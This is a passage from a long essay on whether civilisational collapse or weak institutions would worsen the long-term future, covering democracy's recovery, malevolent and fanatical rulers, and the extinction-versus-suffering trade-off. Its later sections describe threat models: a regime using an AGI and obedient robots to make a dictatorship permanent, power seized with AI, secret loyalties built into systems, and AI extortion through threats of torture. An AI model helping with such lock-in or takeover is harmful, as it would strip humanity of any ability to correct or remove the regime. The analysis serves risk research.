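Democracy could also end in countries whose people survive. A government that has to ration food and turn away refugee ships has strong reasons to use emergency powers, and *No Place to Hide?* notes that societies tend to become more authoritarian during and after crises. Argentina had six military coups between 1930 and 1976, and coups ended democracy in Chile and Uruguay in 1973. But all three countries were democracies again by 1990. The review also cites historical research finding that societies with broader political participation tended to cope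 better with the cold decades after 536, a rough analogue of nuclear winter.

All this is a better answer to Beckstead than to MacAskill, whose argument is about what would replace democracies and who never said that they would suffer more than dictatorships.

### Rolling the dice again

In the Forethought essay, MacAskill calls today's level of democracy "higher than we should expect given a reroll of history". A reroll means running the last few thousand years again with different accidents. If our own history is one of the luckier runs, people forced to start again after a catastrophe could end up with more democracy than we have now, but they would probably end up with less.

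In *Odds of recovering values after collapse?*, Aldred (2022) put a similar question to readers of an online forum. Aldred asked them to imagine 100 worlds like ours in which a collapse of civilisation kills 90 per cent of people and technology later recovers fully, and to estimate how many would end up with worse values than before and how many with similar or better ones. Aldred gave democracy and equality as examples of good values but let readers use their own standards. The question concerns the very long run, so a world whose values were worse for thousands of years and then caught up counts as "similar".

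| Who answered | Worse | Similar | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldred | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Sharmake | 69 | 30 | 1 |
| Charles Guthmann | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Jack_S | 45 | not used | 55 |

These are four people's informal guesses, and Guthmann admitted to having almost no idea, so they are evidence of little beyond disagreement. Another reader, David Manheim, gave no numbers but expected most modern values to survive if fewer than 99 per cent of people died, though he warned that some norms might never recover.

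The larger argument is sensitive to such guesses. If worse values would reduce the future's worth by a tenth and better values would raise it by a tenth, Aldred's answer implies an average loss of 2 per cent, Sharmake's a loss of 6.8 per cent, and Jack_S's a gain of 1 per cent. The break-even loss for nuclear war, on the superforecasters' figures, was about 1.9 per cent, though it would be higher for wars as deadly as this one, because they are less likely.

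Jack_S and Manheim argued about whether our history has been lucky. Jack_S pointed out that the Nazi, Soviet or Japanese empire might have dominated the world in the last century, and that some people would put our history in the top tenth of possible histories. Manheim saw no reason to think so, since a different dominant empire might have reached a more equal economy sooner. Jack_S conceded that there was no strong reason to assume good or bad luck over a longer period.

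One of Jack_S's examples of a small historical change that would have had large moral effects is Christianity keeping the ban on pork. Someone who cares about farmed animals might well think history went badly on that point. The United States was a democracy when its farmers pioneered factory farming, so luck in getting democracy doesn't imply luck in getting concern for powerless creatures. That concern probably matters more than democracy for suffering risks.

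Another reason for doubt, according to OscarD, is that people in every period tend to admire the values they grew up with. Romans probably believed they had made moral progress too. OscarD still finds the direct case for moral progress strong enough to outweigh this concern and, with little confidence, mentions an argument on MacAskill's side. People in a world without democracies would be unlikely to ask how common democracy is across possible histories, so the fact that we are asking is some evidence that our world is unusually democratic.

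### What the survivors would inherit

The weak point in the argument is the comparison with a fresh roll. Survivors would remember elections, own books about them and have grown up believing that slavery is wrong. Let $D$ be the present level of democracy, $\mu$ the average level across imagined re-runs of history, and $m$ the share of present political culture that survivors pass on. A simple guess at the level after recovery is

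$$mD+(1-m)\mu,$$

which is lower than the present level by $(1-m)(D-\mu)$. If 60 per cent of countries are democratic now and the average re-run would give 30 per cent, a complete reset costs 30 percentage points. If survivors pass on four fifths of their political culture, the loss is 6 points. (All these figures are invented.)

The pessimistic argument that Jack_S described assumes that $m$ is close to zero, because any real collapse would destroy education and literacy. That is hard to believe of the first generation in this scenario, since nearly a billion people would survive, about as many as lived in 1800, and most adults today can read. It is easier to believe of later generations. OscarD expects memories of democracy to stay fairly strong for tens or hundreds of years in places like Australia, but perhaps not for thousands. MacAskill's argument is therefore weak if industry returns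 within a century or two, but much stronger if recovery takes a couple of thousand years, which Rodriguez thought might be the longest it would take.

Putz argues that survivors would also have a huge economic incentive to understand the previous civilisation, since anyone who knew which technologies were coming could get rich and scientists would know which fields were promising. But this gives people a reason to save engineering manuals, not books on the rights of minorities, which would not make anyone rich. Much of what people now write also exists only on drives that lose data after some years without power. OscarD suggests stocking disaster-proof libraries with moral literature, which would be cheap but would not ensure that survivors took the books seriously.

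### Four origins among 74 civilisations

Even if people lost all memory of democracy, they might invent it again. To estimate how often this happens, OscarD had Claude, an AI model, list 74 major civilisations and score each one for how democratic it was and how much earlier democracies had influenced it. OscarD quickly checked the borderline cases by hand. About four civilisations seem to have developed democracy independently: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois of North America and Tlaxcala in central Mexico. The other democratic civilisations inherited it, mostly from Greece.

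OscarD had previously known only of Athens, so the count was a pleasant surprise. If each isolated society has a 4 in 74 chance of developing democracy, the chance that at least one of 36 societies does so is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{70}{74}\right)^{36}\approx 86\%.$$

With only two true origins instead of four, the figure would be 63 per cent.

OscarD calls this weak evidence. It is often unclear whether an ancient society was democratic or whether it borrowed the idea, and democracy might have appeared around the time of industrialisation even without ancient examples. Many of the 74 civilisations also had contact with one another, so they are not independent cases. "Democratic" is used broadly here, since Athens excluded women and kept slaves. However, most of these societies had no model to copy, so the count probably understates the chance that survivors who had heard of parliaments would return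 to democracy.

One democracy among dozens of communities would not make a democratic world unless it came to lead the others. OscarD thinks it might, because inclusive political institutions seem to help economies grow over long periods, and the communities that matter most for the long term are those that rebuild industry first and spread across the emptied continents. This is a good argument, but it applies less strongly to rebuilding than to invention. Britain industrialised when only a small minority of its people could vote. The Soviet Union and South Korea grew quickly under dictatorships by adopting technology that other countries had already developed, and survivors would do much the same with the old world's technology.

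### Ruthless and cooperative survivors

MacAskill's other worry was that people would become less cooperative and less impartial. Ruthless people might do well in the first months by seizing food and fuel. OscarD accepts this but suspects that cooperative communities would outlast armed loners over several years. People need to work together to plant crops, guard them and share the harvest, and those who have robbed their neighbours can't easily ask them for seed. OscarD still considers the overall effect unclear.

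Natural selection among communities seems likely to favour cooperation within them. It gives much less reason to expect impartiality, which matters more to outsiders, animals and any future digital minds. Selection could easily favour cooperation against strangers too, since a disciplined village can be very effective at raiding its neighbours. Research on civil wars found a similar pattern, with people more loyal to their own side and lastingly hostile to the enemy.

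Survivors might also become more careful about dangerous technology. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the collection that contains MacAskill's essay, calls this benefit real but limited and gives COVID-19 as an example. The world is not much better prepared for another pandemic than before, the subject has become more political, and confidence in vaccines seems to have fallen. OscarD agrees that the benefit would probably be small, and adds that states might trust each other less afterwards. A nuclear war that killed most of humanity would make a far deeper impression than COVID-19 did, but no one knows what people would learn from it. They might decide never to race for a weapon again, or they might decide that their country must not fall behind in the next race.

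OscarD expects values overall to slip part of the way back towards the historical average, but to end up roughly as good as today's.

### Who would repopulate the world

Most of this debate assumes that the surviving population will grow again. Rodriguez took her growth rates from periods when large families were normal, which they no longer are in most rich countries. Canadian women have about 1.5 children each and Nigerian women about five, though Canada has far more land and wealth per person. Family size seems to depend at least as much on custom as on resources.

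Customs about family size change slowly. A nuclear war would probably not make a young woman who had planned on one or two children want five. Births might rise for a while as contraceptives ran out and pensions disappeared. If women each raised four children to adulthood, the population would double every generation and grow from 1 billion to 8 billion in three generations. But if industry returned quickly, small families would probably return with it, and the population would peak well below its present size. If industry did not return and the population grew at the same rate as it did from 1000 to 1500, it would take about 2,000 years to reach 8 billion.

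The groups that kept growing might have quite different values from those common before the collapse. Today, the groups with the largest families in rich countries are mostly religious communities with fixed roles for women, such as the Hutterites in North America and Haredi Jews in Israel. A government could try to raise the birth rate, but this has proved difficult without coercion. Hungary's costly incentives coincided with a rise from about 1.2 to 1.6 children per woman in the decade after 2011, still far below the 2.1 or so needed for a stable population. To achieve a larger rise, a state might have to control people's lives to a degree that few democracies would accept.

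This is a problem for OscarD's refuges. Women in all five of the southern democracies counted earlier have fewer than two children on average. At 1.5 children per woman, each generation is about 70 per cent as large as the last, so 100 million people would shrink to 26 million in four generations. A group of 10 million whose women each raised four children would grow to 160 million in the same time.

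Real populations would not diverge so neatly, because people marry outside their group, move and abandon their parents' beliefs. Also, 26 million people with factories could be more powerful than 160 million without them. Survivors might have more children out of a shared wish to rebuild, which could go with humane values. Israel, for example, is a rich country with elections and a birth rate above replacement. Past disasters offer little guidance, since the Black Death and the Irish famine struck societies that had not yet switched to small families. Still, population growth as well as economic growth would help determine whose values spread, and the two might favour different societies.

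### Collapsing more than once

A rebuilt civilisation could collapse again. *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* (Arepo, 2023) describes a cycle in which civilisation reaches a dangerous level of technology, falls back and advances again. The model has no separate stage for the struggle to survive, because Rodriguez had concluded that people would almost certainly get through it. It treats the present dangerous period separately from all later ones, so users can give the later ones different odds. The calculators introduced in *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* estimate the chance that humanity eventually becomes a secure interstellar civilisation after any number of such catastrophes.

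A stripped-down version shows where values come in. Suppose that each attempt to get through the dangerous period ends in a lastingly good world with probability $g$, a lastingly bad one with probability $b$, or a collapse with probability $c$, after which people try again. If every attempt has the same odds, the chance of eventually reaching the bad world is

$$b+cb+c^2b+\dots=\frac{b}{1-c}=\frac{b}{b+g}.$$

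A collapse during an attempt doesn't change this number. OscarD's war breaks out before anyone has built superintelligence, so on this model it harms the long-term future only if the next attempt has worse odds than the present one. For example, if an attempt that ends without a collapse has a 60 per cent chance of a good outcome now but only a 50 per cent chance in every later attempt, the war raises the chance of a lastingly bad world from 40 to 50 per cent. A collapse after humanity had come through safely would be worse, because people would have to face the whole danger again.

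Even if values recovered completely, later civilisations might have worse odds of rebuilding, because each one uses up the coal, oil and phosphate that are easiest to reach. After several collapses, there might be too little left for another civilisation to industrialise. That would be a tragedy for someone who wants humanity to flourish in space, but a much smaller worry for someone concerned only with suffering on a cosmic scale.

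Models of this kind track movement between stages of technology, and users have to account for any effect of values by changing the odds. Users can then calculate a long-term figure from a guess about the survivors' politics, but the model doesn't make that guess more accurate.

### Damage that lasts only long enough

David Denkenberger, who co-founded an organisation that plans how to feed people after a loss of sunlight, replied to OscarD. He was willing to suppose that democracy and good values would eventually return in a world that developed much as ours has. But he argued that the world might be more vulnerable to a global totalitarian government in the meantime, and that such a government could become permanent. Temporarily worse values could also shape the values of artificial general intelligence, which might then preserve them indefinitely.

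Democracy would then have to return before a permanent takeover. It returned after most banking crises, but recovery from this war would probably take much longer. If the yearly chance of a permanent takeover is $\lambda$ and the yearly chance that democracy recovers is $\rho$, and both stay constant, the takeover comes first with probability $\lambda/(\lambda+\rho)$. Suppose recovery takes a century on average, so that $\rho$ is 1 per cent. A yearly takeover risk of 0.1 per cent then gives a 9 per cent chance of permanent damage, and a risk of 1 per cent gives a 50 per cent chance. Many worlds would count as "similar" in Aldred's question if bad values wore off, but as "worse" if Denkenberger is right.

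The speed of recovery therefore has two opposite effects. A quick recovery preserves the memory of democracy but brings back AI while the survivors may still hate their wartime enemies. A slow one gives both the hatred and the memory of democracy time to fade. Denkenberger's worry is most serious if technology returns within a few generations, which is also when OscarD's argument from cultural memory is strongest.

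OscarD's case would be weaker if historians found that democracies under prolonged rationing and isolation usually gave up elections permanently. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945 and then voted Winston Churchill out, which is encouraging, but it had allies and imported food throughout the war. MacAskill's case would be weaker if specialists repeated the count of 74 civilisations with agreed definitions and found many more independent democracies, or if they found that isolated communities often kept their political customs for centuries after losing contact with the state they learned them from.

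Engineers could provide the most useful evidence on Denkenberger's reply by estimating how long data centres in Australia or Brazil would keep running on local power and spare parts, and whether a world of under a billion people could make new chips. If the existing computers soon failed and nobody could replace them, the survivors' politics would have generations to recover.

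## How weak institutions could lead to suffering on a vast scale

A badly governed world can be miserable and still fall far short of an s-risk. North Korea's government keeps most of its 26 million people poor and afraid. If every country were governed that way, billions of people would suffer, but on only one planet. For the future to hold vastly more suffering than Earth's past, somebody would need the technology to create or reach enormous numbers of sentient beings. Whoever controlled that technology would have to want those beings to suffer, or be willing to let them. Everyone else would have to be unable or unwilling to intervene, and the situation would have to last.

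### Baumann's four risk factors

Baumann's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Risk factors for s-risks*, describes four risk factors: advanced technology, too little effort at prevention, weak security against people who want to do harm, and polarisation between groups with very different values. Prevention may fail because people don't see the danger in time, are competing too hard to be careful, or don't care.

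How a breakdown affects these factors depends on whether technology survives it. The entries in this table are inferences from Baumann's list and the effects of past disasters.

| Risk factor | Governments fail but technology survives | Civilisation collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced technology and space settlement | Little change, or faster development if states race | Falls sharply, perhaps for centuries |
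| Too little prevention | Rises, because rivals neglect distant dangers | Rises, because survivors have more urgent worries |
| Weak security against malevolent people | Rises | Rises, but such people can do only local harm |
| Hostility and polarisation | Rises | Rises between former enemies, though some groups lose contact |

Collapse therefore makes politics more dangerous but also removes the technology that suffering on a cosmic scale requires. Baumann notes that without advanced technology, the amount of suffering is limited even if everything else goes wrong. This protection lasts only until the technology returns. He adds that s-risks depend on the state of the world once people have developed every technology they ever will, so a delay changes little unless people use it to rebuild decent institutions first.

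The worst sequence of events may be one in which the technology survives, such as a pandemic that turns states against each other but leaves the data centres running. A quick industrial recovery would also be dangerous, because the survivors might still hate their wartime enemies.

Baumann guesses that a world with all four factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with one, because the healthy parts of a society can partly make up for the others. If few people care about suffering but the government tries to give every group's concerns some weight, those few may still win protections for powerless minds that require little of others. Courts that enforce a ban on deliberate harm may prevent the worst outcomes even when groups hate each other. In a society with neither a fair government nor working courts, nothing makes up for such indifference or hatred.

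Suppose an s-risk has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening, and each of two factors would triple that chance. One factor alone raises it to 0.3 per cent. Both together raise it to 0.9 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent if their effects were added. Institutional collapse is especially worrying on this model because it tends to cause several factors at once. If each factor has a 30 per cent chance of arising, the average risk is about 0.26 per cent when they arise independently and 0.34 per cent when they always arise together.

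All these numbers are invented, and nobody can test Baumann's guess on events that have never happened. Smaller atrocities fit it reasonably well. The Holocaust, for example, required a modern state, leaders full of hatred, and courts too weak to stop them.

### Cruel leaders who rise in disorder

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) examines what happens when unusually cruel people gain power. Althaus and Baumann use "malevolent" to describe people with very high levels of some of these four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Hitler ordered the filming of the deaths of men who had plotted to kill him and, according to Albert Speer, watched the film repeatedly.

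Disorder favours malevolent people because it rewards ruthlessness. Where no court punishes murder, contenders for power who are reluctant to kill or betray their rivals are at a serious disadvantage. Suppose one contender in a hundred is malevolent and, in a lawless struggle, is 20 times as likely to win as any of the others. The chance of a malevolent ruler would then be about 17 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if all had equal chances.

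This step is plausible, though the evidence for it comes mostly from famous dictators. Althaus and Baumann admit that historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in rulers who did great harm. Power can also corrupt people who were fairly decent when they gained it, and screening out malevolent candidates would do little to prevent that. Khrushchev and Gorbachev are better evidence, because they shared much of Stalin's ideology but caused far less harm. But they also ruled in easier times, so character may explain only part of the difference. Althaus and Baumann call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen broad dangers such as war and corruption "fairly weak".

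People often fail to recognise a malevolent leader in time. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he didn't think he himself was wrong about Stalin. After a collapse, with newspapers closed and records lost, a charming sadist would be even harder to identify.

This could lead to an s-risk because of the technology such a ruler might acquire. Past tyrants needed guards and prisons for every group of victims, but a ruler with advanced AI could copy minds and torment any number of them with few resources. Althaus and Baumann also expect malevolent people to take more risks when developing AI and to be more willing to make threats, so a malevolent leader could cause vast suffering without intending it.

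### Fanatics and the wish to punish

Many people who commit atrocities are sincere believers rather than sadists. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanatics as people who are completely certain of their doctrine, divide humanity into good and evil, and accept any amount of violence for the cause. By the essay's count, such ideologies were a major cause of eight of the ten worst cases of deliberate mass killing since 1800. Fanatical actors were responsible for about 69 per cent of all deaths from mass violence in that period, and democracies for less than 3 per cent.

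The essay acknowledges that these figures depend on many judgement calls. For example, it counts the Second World War as three separate atrocities, and its starting date of 1800 excludes most deaths from the slave trades. One reader objected that the early Mongol Empire killed on an enormous scale while tolerating many religions, and that ideology often just accompanies wars that states would have fought anyway. This is a good objection to blaming fanaticism for most wars, but it is less convincing for Stalin's Great Purge, which the same reader called useless and self-destructive and blamed on ideology.

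For s-risks, the motive matters more than the number of deaths. A conqueror has little reason to keep hurting people who have surrendered, whereas someone who believes that enemies deserve endless torment has no reason to stop. The essay includes a survey of attitudes to extreme punishment among 3,082 adults in six countries, only 1,084 of whom met the inclusion criteria. Among those included, 11 to 14 per cent in the United States, Britain and Pakistan favoured creating a hell and also gave worrying answers to two check questions ("forever" on one and at least 1 per cent on the other), compared with 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

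The survey makes it harder to believe that nobody wishes for endless punishment, and one person with enough power could act on that wish. It doesn't establish that one American in eight would build a hell if they could, because agreeing with a strange hypothetical requires no effort, many participants contradicted themselves, and people paid to take online surveys may click through such questions without much thought.

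Disorder can help fanatics as well as sadists. Most fanatical leaders, including Lenin and Mao, took power through revolutions or coups, and the Holocaust began less than 25 years after the Nazi party was founded. The research on banking crises also found that the far right gained support, although this effect usually faded within a decade. Research on wars found lasting hostility towards former enemies but little sign of a general shift towards authoritarian values. A breakdown is therefore more likely to give a small extreme movement a chance to take power than to make a whole population fanatical.

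The essay on fanaticism also gives several reasons to expect fanatics to lose in the long run. They quarrel with potential allies, reject inconvenient evidence and drive talented people abroad. Nazi Germany lost many of its best physicists this way, and some of them helped its enemies. But these weaknesses matter most when a fanatical state has to compete with open societies. After a worldwide collapse, much would depend on whether strong democracies survived somewhere. OscarD expects some to survive in the southern hemisphere.

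### A dictatorship that never ends

Until now, death or defeat has ended every tyrant's rule. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than 13 years, and both the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. In Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian rule, in which the state tries to control nearly all of life, has been short-lived by nature or only by luck.

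Caplan argues that a totalitarian state lasts only if each new leader believes in the system as firmly as the last. While freer countries exist, the state must either expose its future leaders to foreign ideas, which weaken their faith in the system, or fall dangerously far behind its rivals. He therefore considers the main dangers to be any technology that solves this succession problem and movement towards a world government, which would leave no freer countries for comparison.

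The historical record is too short to settle how long such regimes can last. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the subject, treats the fall of past totalitarian regimes as inevitable, but North Korea's has survived since 1948, and power there has passed from father to son twice. The most extreme regimes have rarely fallen to popular revolt, and it was foreign armies that removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. This supports Caplan's concern about world government, since no foreign army would exist to remove a regime that ruled everywhere.

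In a post for Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. Spread evenly, that risk would be about half a per cent per century. Caplan called the estimate guesswork, and no data could confirm or refute it. It also dates from long before anyone could describe in detail how a machine might succeed a human ruler.

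MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how a state that dominates the world could make its constitution last indefinitely. The account is based largely on work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. The state would train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. It would then build all its military and police robots to obey the constitution, and let the AGI settle any disputes about what it means. MacAskill compares this to being able to summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. The state would store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single attack could destroy it. As later versions learned and changed, the original would check whether their goals had drifted.

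A dictator who could copy his own mind might not need a successor. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who gives copies of himself every important post in the party, the police and the army. A regime that could design its future citizens might not need police, because it could create people who would never want to rebel.

These technologies don't all have to exist when somebody takes power. MacAskill suggests that a regime could reach *lock-in escape velocity*, where its leaders secure their rule for 10 years, use those years to secure another 20, then use those to secure another 40, and so on. Whether this would work depends on how quickly the risk of losing power shrinks from one period to the next. If the risk is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in each later one, the leaders have about an 81 per cent chance of ruling forever. If it stays at 10 per cent, they are certain to fall eventually,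 but they have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or more than 10,000 years.

The argument is strongest in explaining why the past is a poor guide. Death, disloyal guards and foreign rivals ended earlier dictatorships, and advanced AI could in principle remove all three. The argument is weaker on whether anyone could build an AGI that keeps the same goals for thousands of years, because nobody has kept a complex system stable for that long. Robin Hanson objects in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that "forever" is the wrong word, because even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation for a very long time would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. Even if he is right, a billion years would be more than long enough for an s-risk.

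### Seizing power with AI

Would-be dictators have always needed other people's help to take power. When hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, their coup failed within three days, partly because special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems and robots did most of the work of soldiers, police and officials, plotters could succeed without persuading anybody, provided the machines obeyed them.

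*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that AI might also make it possible to seize power mainly through manipulation, with very little violence. It describes the danger as especially acute in the United States, where a few companies hold the most advanced systems. One reader went further, arguing that a small oligarchy will by default govern superintelligence, whoever wins the race to build it, because a chief executive or a board decides what a company's AI systems do. The same reader thought the government could still step in.

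Institutions therefore matter even if nothing collapses. A legislature could require military AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, and it could forbid any one person from controlling them. Courts and inspectors could check that developers had not built secret loyalties into these systems. A parliament paralysed by a crisis might do none of this, and an emergency would give the executive an excuse to demand machines that obey without question. This link between weak institutions and permanent dictatorship is more direct than Tomasik's chain from catastrophe to war to an AI race, because it doesn't require a war.

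A permanent dictatorship would usually be an existential catastrophe, but it need not involve suffering on a cosmic scale. The dictator might never leave Earth, might prefer contented subjects, or might later change course. Citizens designed to love the regime might not suffer much. The greatest danger would probably be to people the ruler hated and to minds that nobody in power cared about. MacAskill thinks that people who take over the world are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and a ruler with no rivals would have nobody to restrain such impulses.

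Some attempts to reduce the other dangers could make totalitarianism more likely. Baumann's worry about weak law enforcement seems to imply a need for stronger policing, perhaps global, to stop malevolent people from using dangerous technology. Caplan fears that exaggerated predictions of doom will be used to justify a world government that later turns totalitarian. Survivors of an actual catastrophe would have an even better reason to demand a world government. The two concerns are compatible if governments share power and can check one another, but a frightened population might not wait for such safeguards.

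### Threats between powerful actors

If nobody takes over the world, several powers may have to bargain with each other, and some may use threats. For example, one power might care about the welfare of digital minds while another doesn't. The second could threaten to create and torture billions of such minds unless the first gives up some territory. The first might refuse, because giving in would invite more threats. The second might then carry out its threat to protect its reputation, causing vast suffering that neither side wanted for its own sake.

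Such threats can be tempting even when they often fail. Let $y$ be the probability that the target gives in, $G$ what the threatener then gains, and $C$ what it loses by carrying out the threat if the target refuses. A threatener that always follows through expects to profit if

$$yG > (1-y)C.$$

If $G$ is 10 and $C$ is 20, the threat is worth making whenever the target has more than a two-thirds chance of giving in. If that chance is 75 per cent, threateners gain on average but carry out one in four of their threats.

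In a well-run country, extortion is a crime, and police and courts deter it. Baumann thinks that enforcing a few basic rules, such as bans on deliberately harming others or threatening to do so, would help prevent the worst outcomes even in a world with polarised values. Nobody can reliably enforce such rules between states, and institutional collapse would destroy some of the treaties and working relationships that partly replace enforcement.

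Hostility makes bargaining harder too. People tend to believe fanatics' threats more readily than their promises, because fanatics openly hate their enemies. This encourages the other side to prepare for war even when a peaceful deal would be better for everyone. Finland refused Soviet demands for territory in 1939 partly because it couldn't trust Stalin not to ask for more. In some disputes, one side also regards what is at stake, such as a holy city, as sacred and may see any compromise over it as a betrayal.

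Distance might make a star system much easier to defend than to attack, in which case a power that settles space early could hold its territory indefinitely. Baumann thinks this could be an even bigger concern for s-risks than strong offensive weapons, since nobody could deter or stop a power that tortured minds within its own borders. The summary of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also raises the possibility that fanatics permanently control part of the universe. Even 1 per cent of the universe could contain an astronomical number of victims.

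Baumann observes that greater compassion might even increase the risk of deliberate harm, presumably because a threat to cause suffering works only on somebody who cares about suffering. A world of kind people could be an attractive target for one ruthless power unless they had found a way to stop it from gaining by such threats.

The Center on Long-Term Risk works mainly on preventing conflict that involves powerful AI systems. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), it sought $400,000 to help pay for its 2026 work. A version posted on LessWrong (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025) describes plans to hire one to three researchers to study AI "personas", the characters that language models take on, which could affect how spiteful or cooperative a model is. The centre also studies *safe Pareto improvements*, changes in how agents bargain that leave every side at least as well off as it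 would otherwise have been.

A surrogate goal is one example. Before any bargaining starts, the designers of an AI system give it an additional goal that they don't care about, such as preventing anyone from making a certain harmless object. The system treats a threat to make the object as seriously as a threat to torture people. A hostile power can then get the same concessions by threatening to make the object, and if bargaining fails and it carries out the threat, nobody suffers. The method doesn't work if the hostile power doubts that the system really has the new goal, or if it prefers to torture people for its own reasons, as a sadist would.

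The centre is also developing ways to judge whether its own proposals would reduce s-risks or make them worse. This caution is sensible because, although bargaining theory explains many human wars fairly well, nobody has watched superintelligent systems negotiate over stakes like these. They might be able to inspect each other's code and prove that they will keep their promises, which would prevent some conflicts, but the same ability could let them prove that they will carry out their threats.

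### Suffering through indifference

None of these routes is necessary for an s-risk. Stable and even democratic institutions could allow vast suffering when the victims have no political power and few people care about them. Factory farming, a precedent, grew up in countries with working courts, free elections and strict laws against cruelty to pets. Good roads, secure property rights and reliable trade helped it expand.

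Something similar could happen to digital minds. Suppose a company runs billions of copies of a program that does useful work, and each copy can suffer. A painless version would cost 2 per cent more to run. No law requires the painless version, customers can't tell the difference, and a competitor that uses the cheaper version can charge less. This could happen without anyone being malevolent. If the company later runs the same program around thousands of stars, the suffering could exceed all the suffering in Earth's history.

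Baumann's point about governments that give some weight to every group's concerns offers some hope here, especially if better technology makes painless methods cheap. But someone has to raise the issue, and the government has to listen. Animal welfare campaigners have persuaded some governments to ban the smallest cages for hens, yet most industrial farming continues. Preventing the suffering of digital minds could require far less sacrifice than giving up cheap meat, or it could require more.

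Lock-in could also make indifference permanent without a dictator. MacAskill points out that moral progress may depend partly on each generation growing up with somewhat different values. Once people can design the preferences of their children and their AI systems, they may pass on their values almost unchanged. If people in 1700 had been able to do this, the acceptance of slavery might have lasted indefinitely. If people do it this century, their lack of concern for farmed animals or digital minds might last just as long.

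*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* predicts that deliberate harm will become more important than accidental harm, because better technology will let powerful people get whatever they want without unwelcome side effects. This is a good reason to expect less disease and hunger, but a weaker reason to expect less suffering like that in factory farms, which people already know about and could reduce if they wanted to.

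The evidence for the political part of this route is stronger than for any of the others, since humans have tolerated the suffering of powerless animals on an enormous scale for decades. It is uncertain whether digital minds will be able to suffer, and whether people will create them in such numbers. Weak institutions could worsen the suffering by failing to enforce whatever protections exist, but a collapse could interrupt it for a time. Factory farms depend on grain, electricity and transport, and most would close if these failed. But survivors would still know how to build the farms, and hunger would give them a strong reason to start again once they had grain to spare.

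## How to weigh extinction against futures full of suffering

People who prioritize preventing extinction and people who prioritize preventing vast suffering disagree mainly about how likely a good future is if humanity survives, how likely a terrible one is, and how much weight suffering deserves. A small model helps to identify which conclusions depend heavily on these quantities and which hardly do.

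### A model with invented numbers

Suppose that if humanity survives this century, it has a 60 per cent chance of a good long-term future worth 1 and a 2 per cent chance of a terrible one worth −10. In the remaining cases the future is worth about nothing, and so is extinction. Let $w$ again be the weight a person gives to suffering (1 for a classical utilitarian). Survival is then worth

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.02 \times 10w = 0.6 - 0.2w.$$

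All these numbers are invented. With them, a classical utilitarian values survival at 0.4 and should regard extinction as a great loss. At a $w$ of 3, the good and the bad cancel out, and someone with a higher $w$ would see extinction as an improvement, at least for the long term.

Now suppose that a war kills billions and leaves the survivors with worse governments and more enemies. The chance of a good future falls to 50 per cent, and the chance of a terrible one rises to 4 per cent. The future is now worth $0.5 - 0.4w$, so the damage is

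$$(0.6-0.2w)-(0.5-0.4w) = 0.1+0.2w.$$

This is a loss for every $w$, and a bigger one for people who care more about suffering.

| Weight on suffering ($w$) | Long-term loss from extinction | Value of the future after the war | Long-term loss from the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| 10 | −1.4 (a gain) | −3.5 | 2.1 |

Once $w$ is above 1.25, the war does more long-term damage than extinction would.

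The agreement about the war holds only if the war makes terrible futures more likely overall. Suppose one such war in five leaves nobody alive, and survivors of the others face a 2.2 per cent chance of a terrible future instead of 4 per cent. The overall chance is then 1.76 per cent, lower than without the war. The damage becomes $0.2 - 0.024w$, so anyone with a $w$ above about 8 would see the war as a long-term benefit. Gloor's test for preventing catastrophes has the same structure.

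The model also leaves out everyone alive today. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* puts the immediate toll of extinction at 7.6 billion premature deaths (the world's population when its author wrote). The deaths in the war count in the same way.

The value of $w$ above which extinction becomes preferable to survival depends heavily on the chance of a terrible future. If that chance were 0.2 per cent, a person would need a $w$ above 30 to prefer extinction. If it were 10 per cent, even a classical utilitarian would prefer it.

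### The case that survival is good on average

Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz made the most thorough attempt to estimate these inputs in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018). They first imagined humanity spreading through space much as it is now, taking animals with it. For every human there are about 10,000 wild vertebrates and at least 100 million insects and spiders, so the result depends heavily on how much a small animal's welfare counts.

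Their model gave a positive result when they weighted animals by number of neurons and a negative one when they used the square root of that number. An animal with a ten-thousandth of a human's neurons counts for a ten-thousandth of a human under the first method and a hundredth under the second. Nobody knows which method is closer to the truth, or whether either is close, so this approach doesn't settle much.

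Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more trust in an argument about what powerful people will want. Future people might value what we would value after long reflection, things we are neutral about, or the opposite of what we value. The last seems rare. Many people would like others to be happy if it required no sacrifice, while few want strangers to suffer for its own sake.

People who care about others might therefore create huge numbers of minds designed for happiness, and hardly anyone would create minds designed for misery. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this happiness could outweigh the accidental suffering of minds built as tools, because the same resources would produce far more happiness in a mind built to be happy than either happiness or suffering in a mind built to work.

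They also suggest that designed minds may not share the bias towards pain that evolution seems to have given animals. One injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal can help it nearly as much, so the worst pains may have become more intense than the best pleasures.

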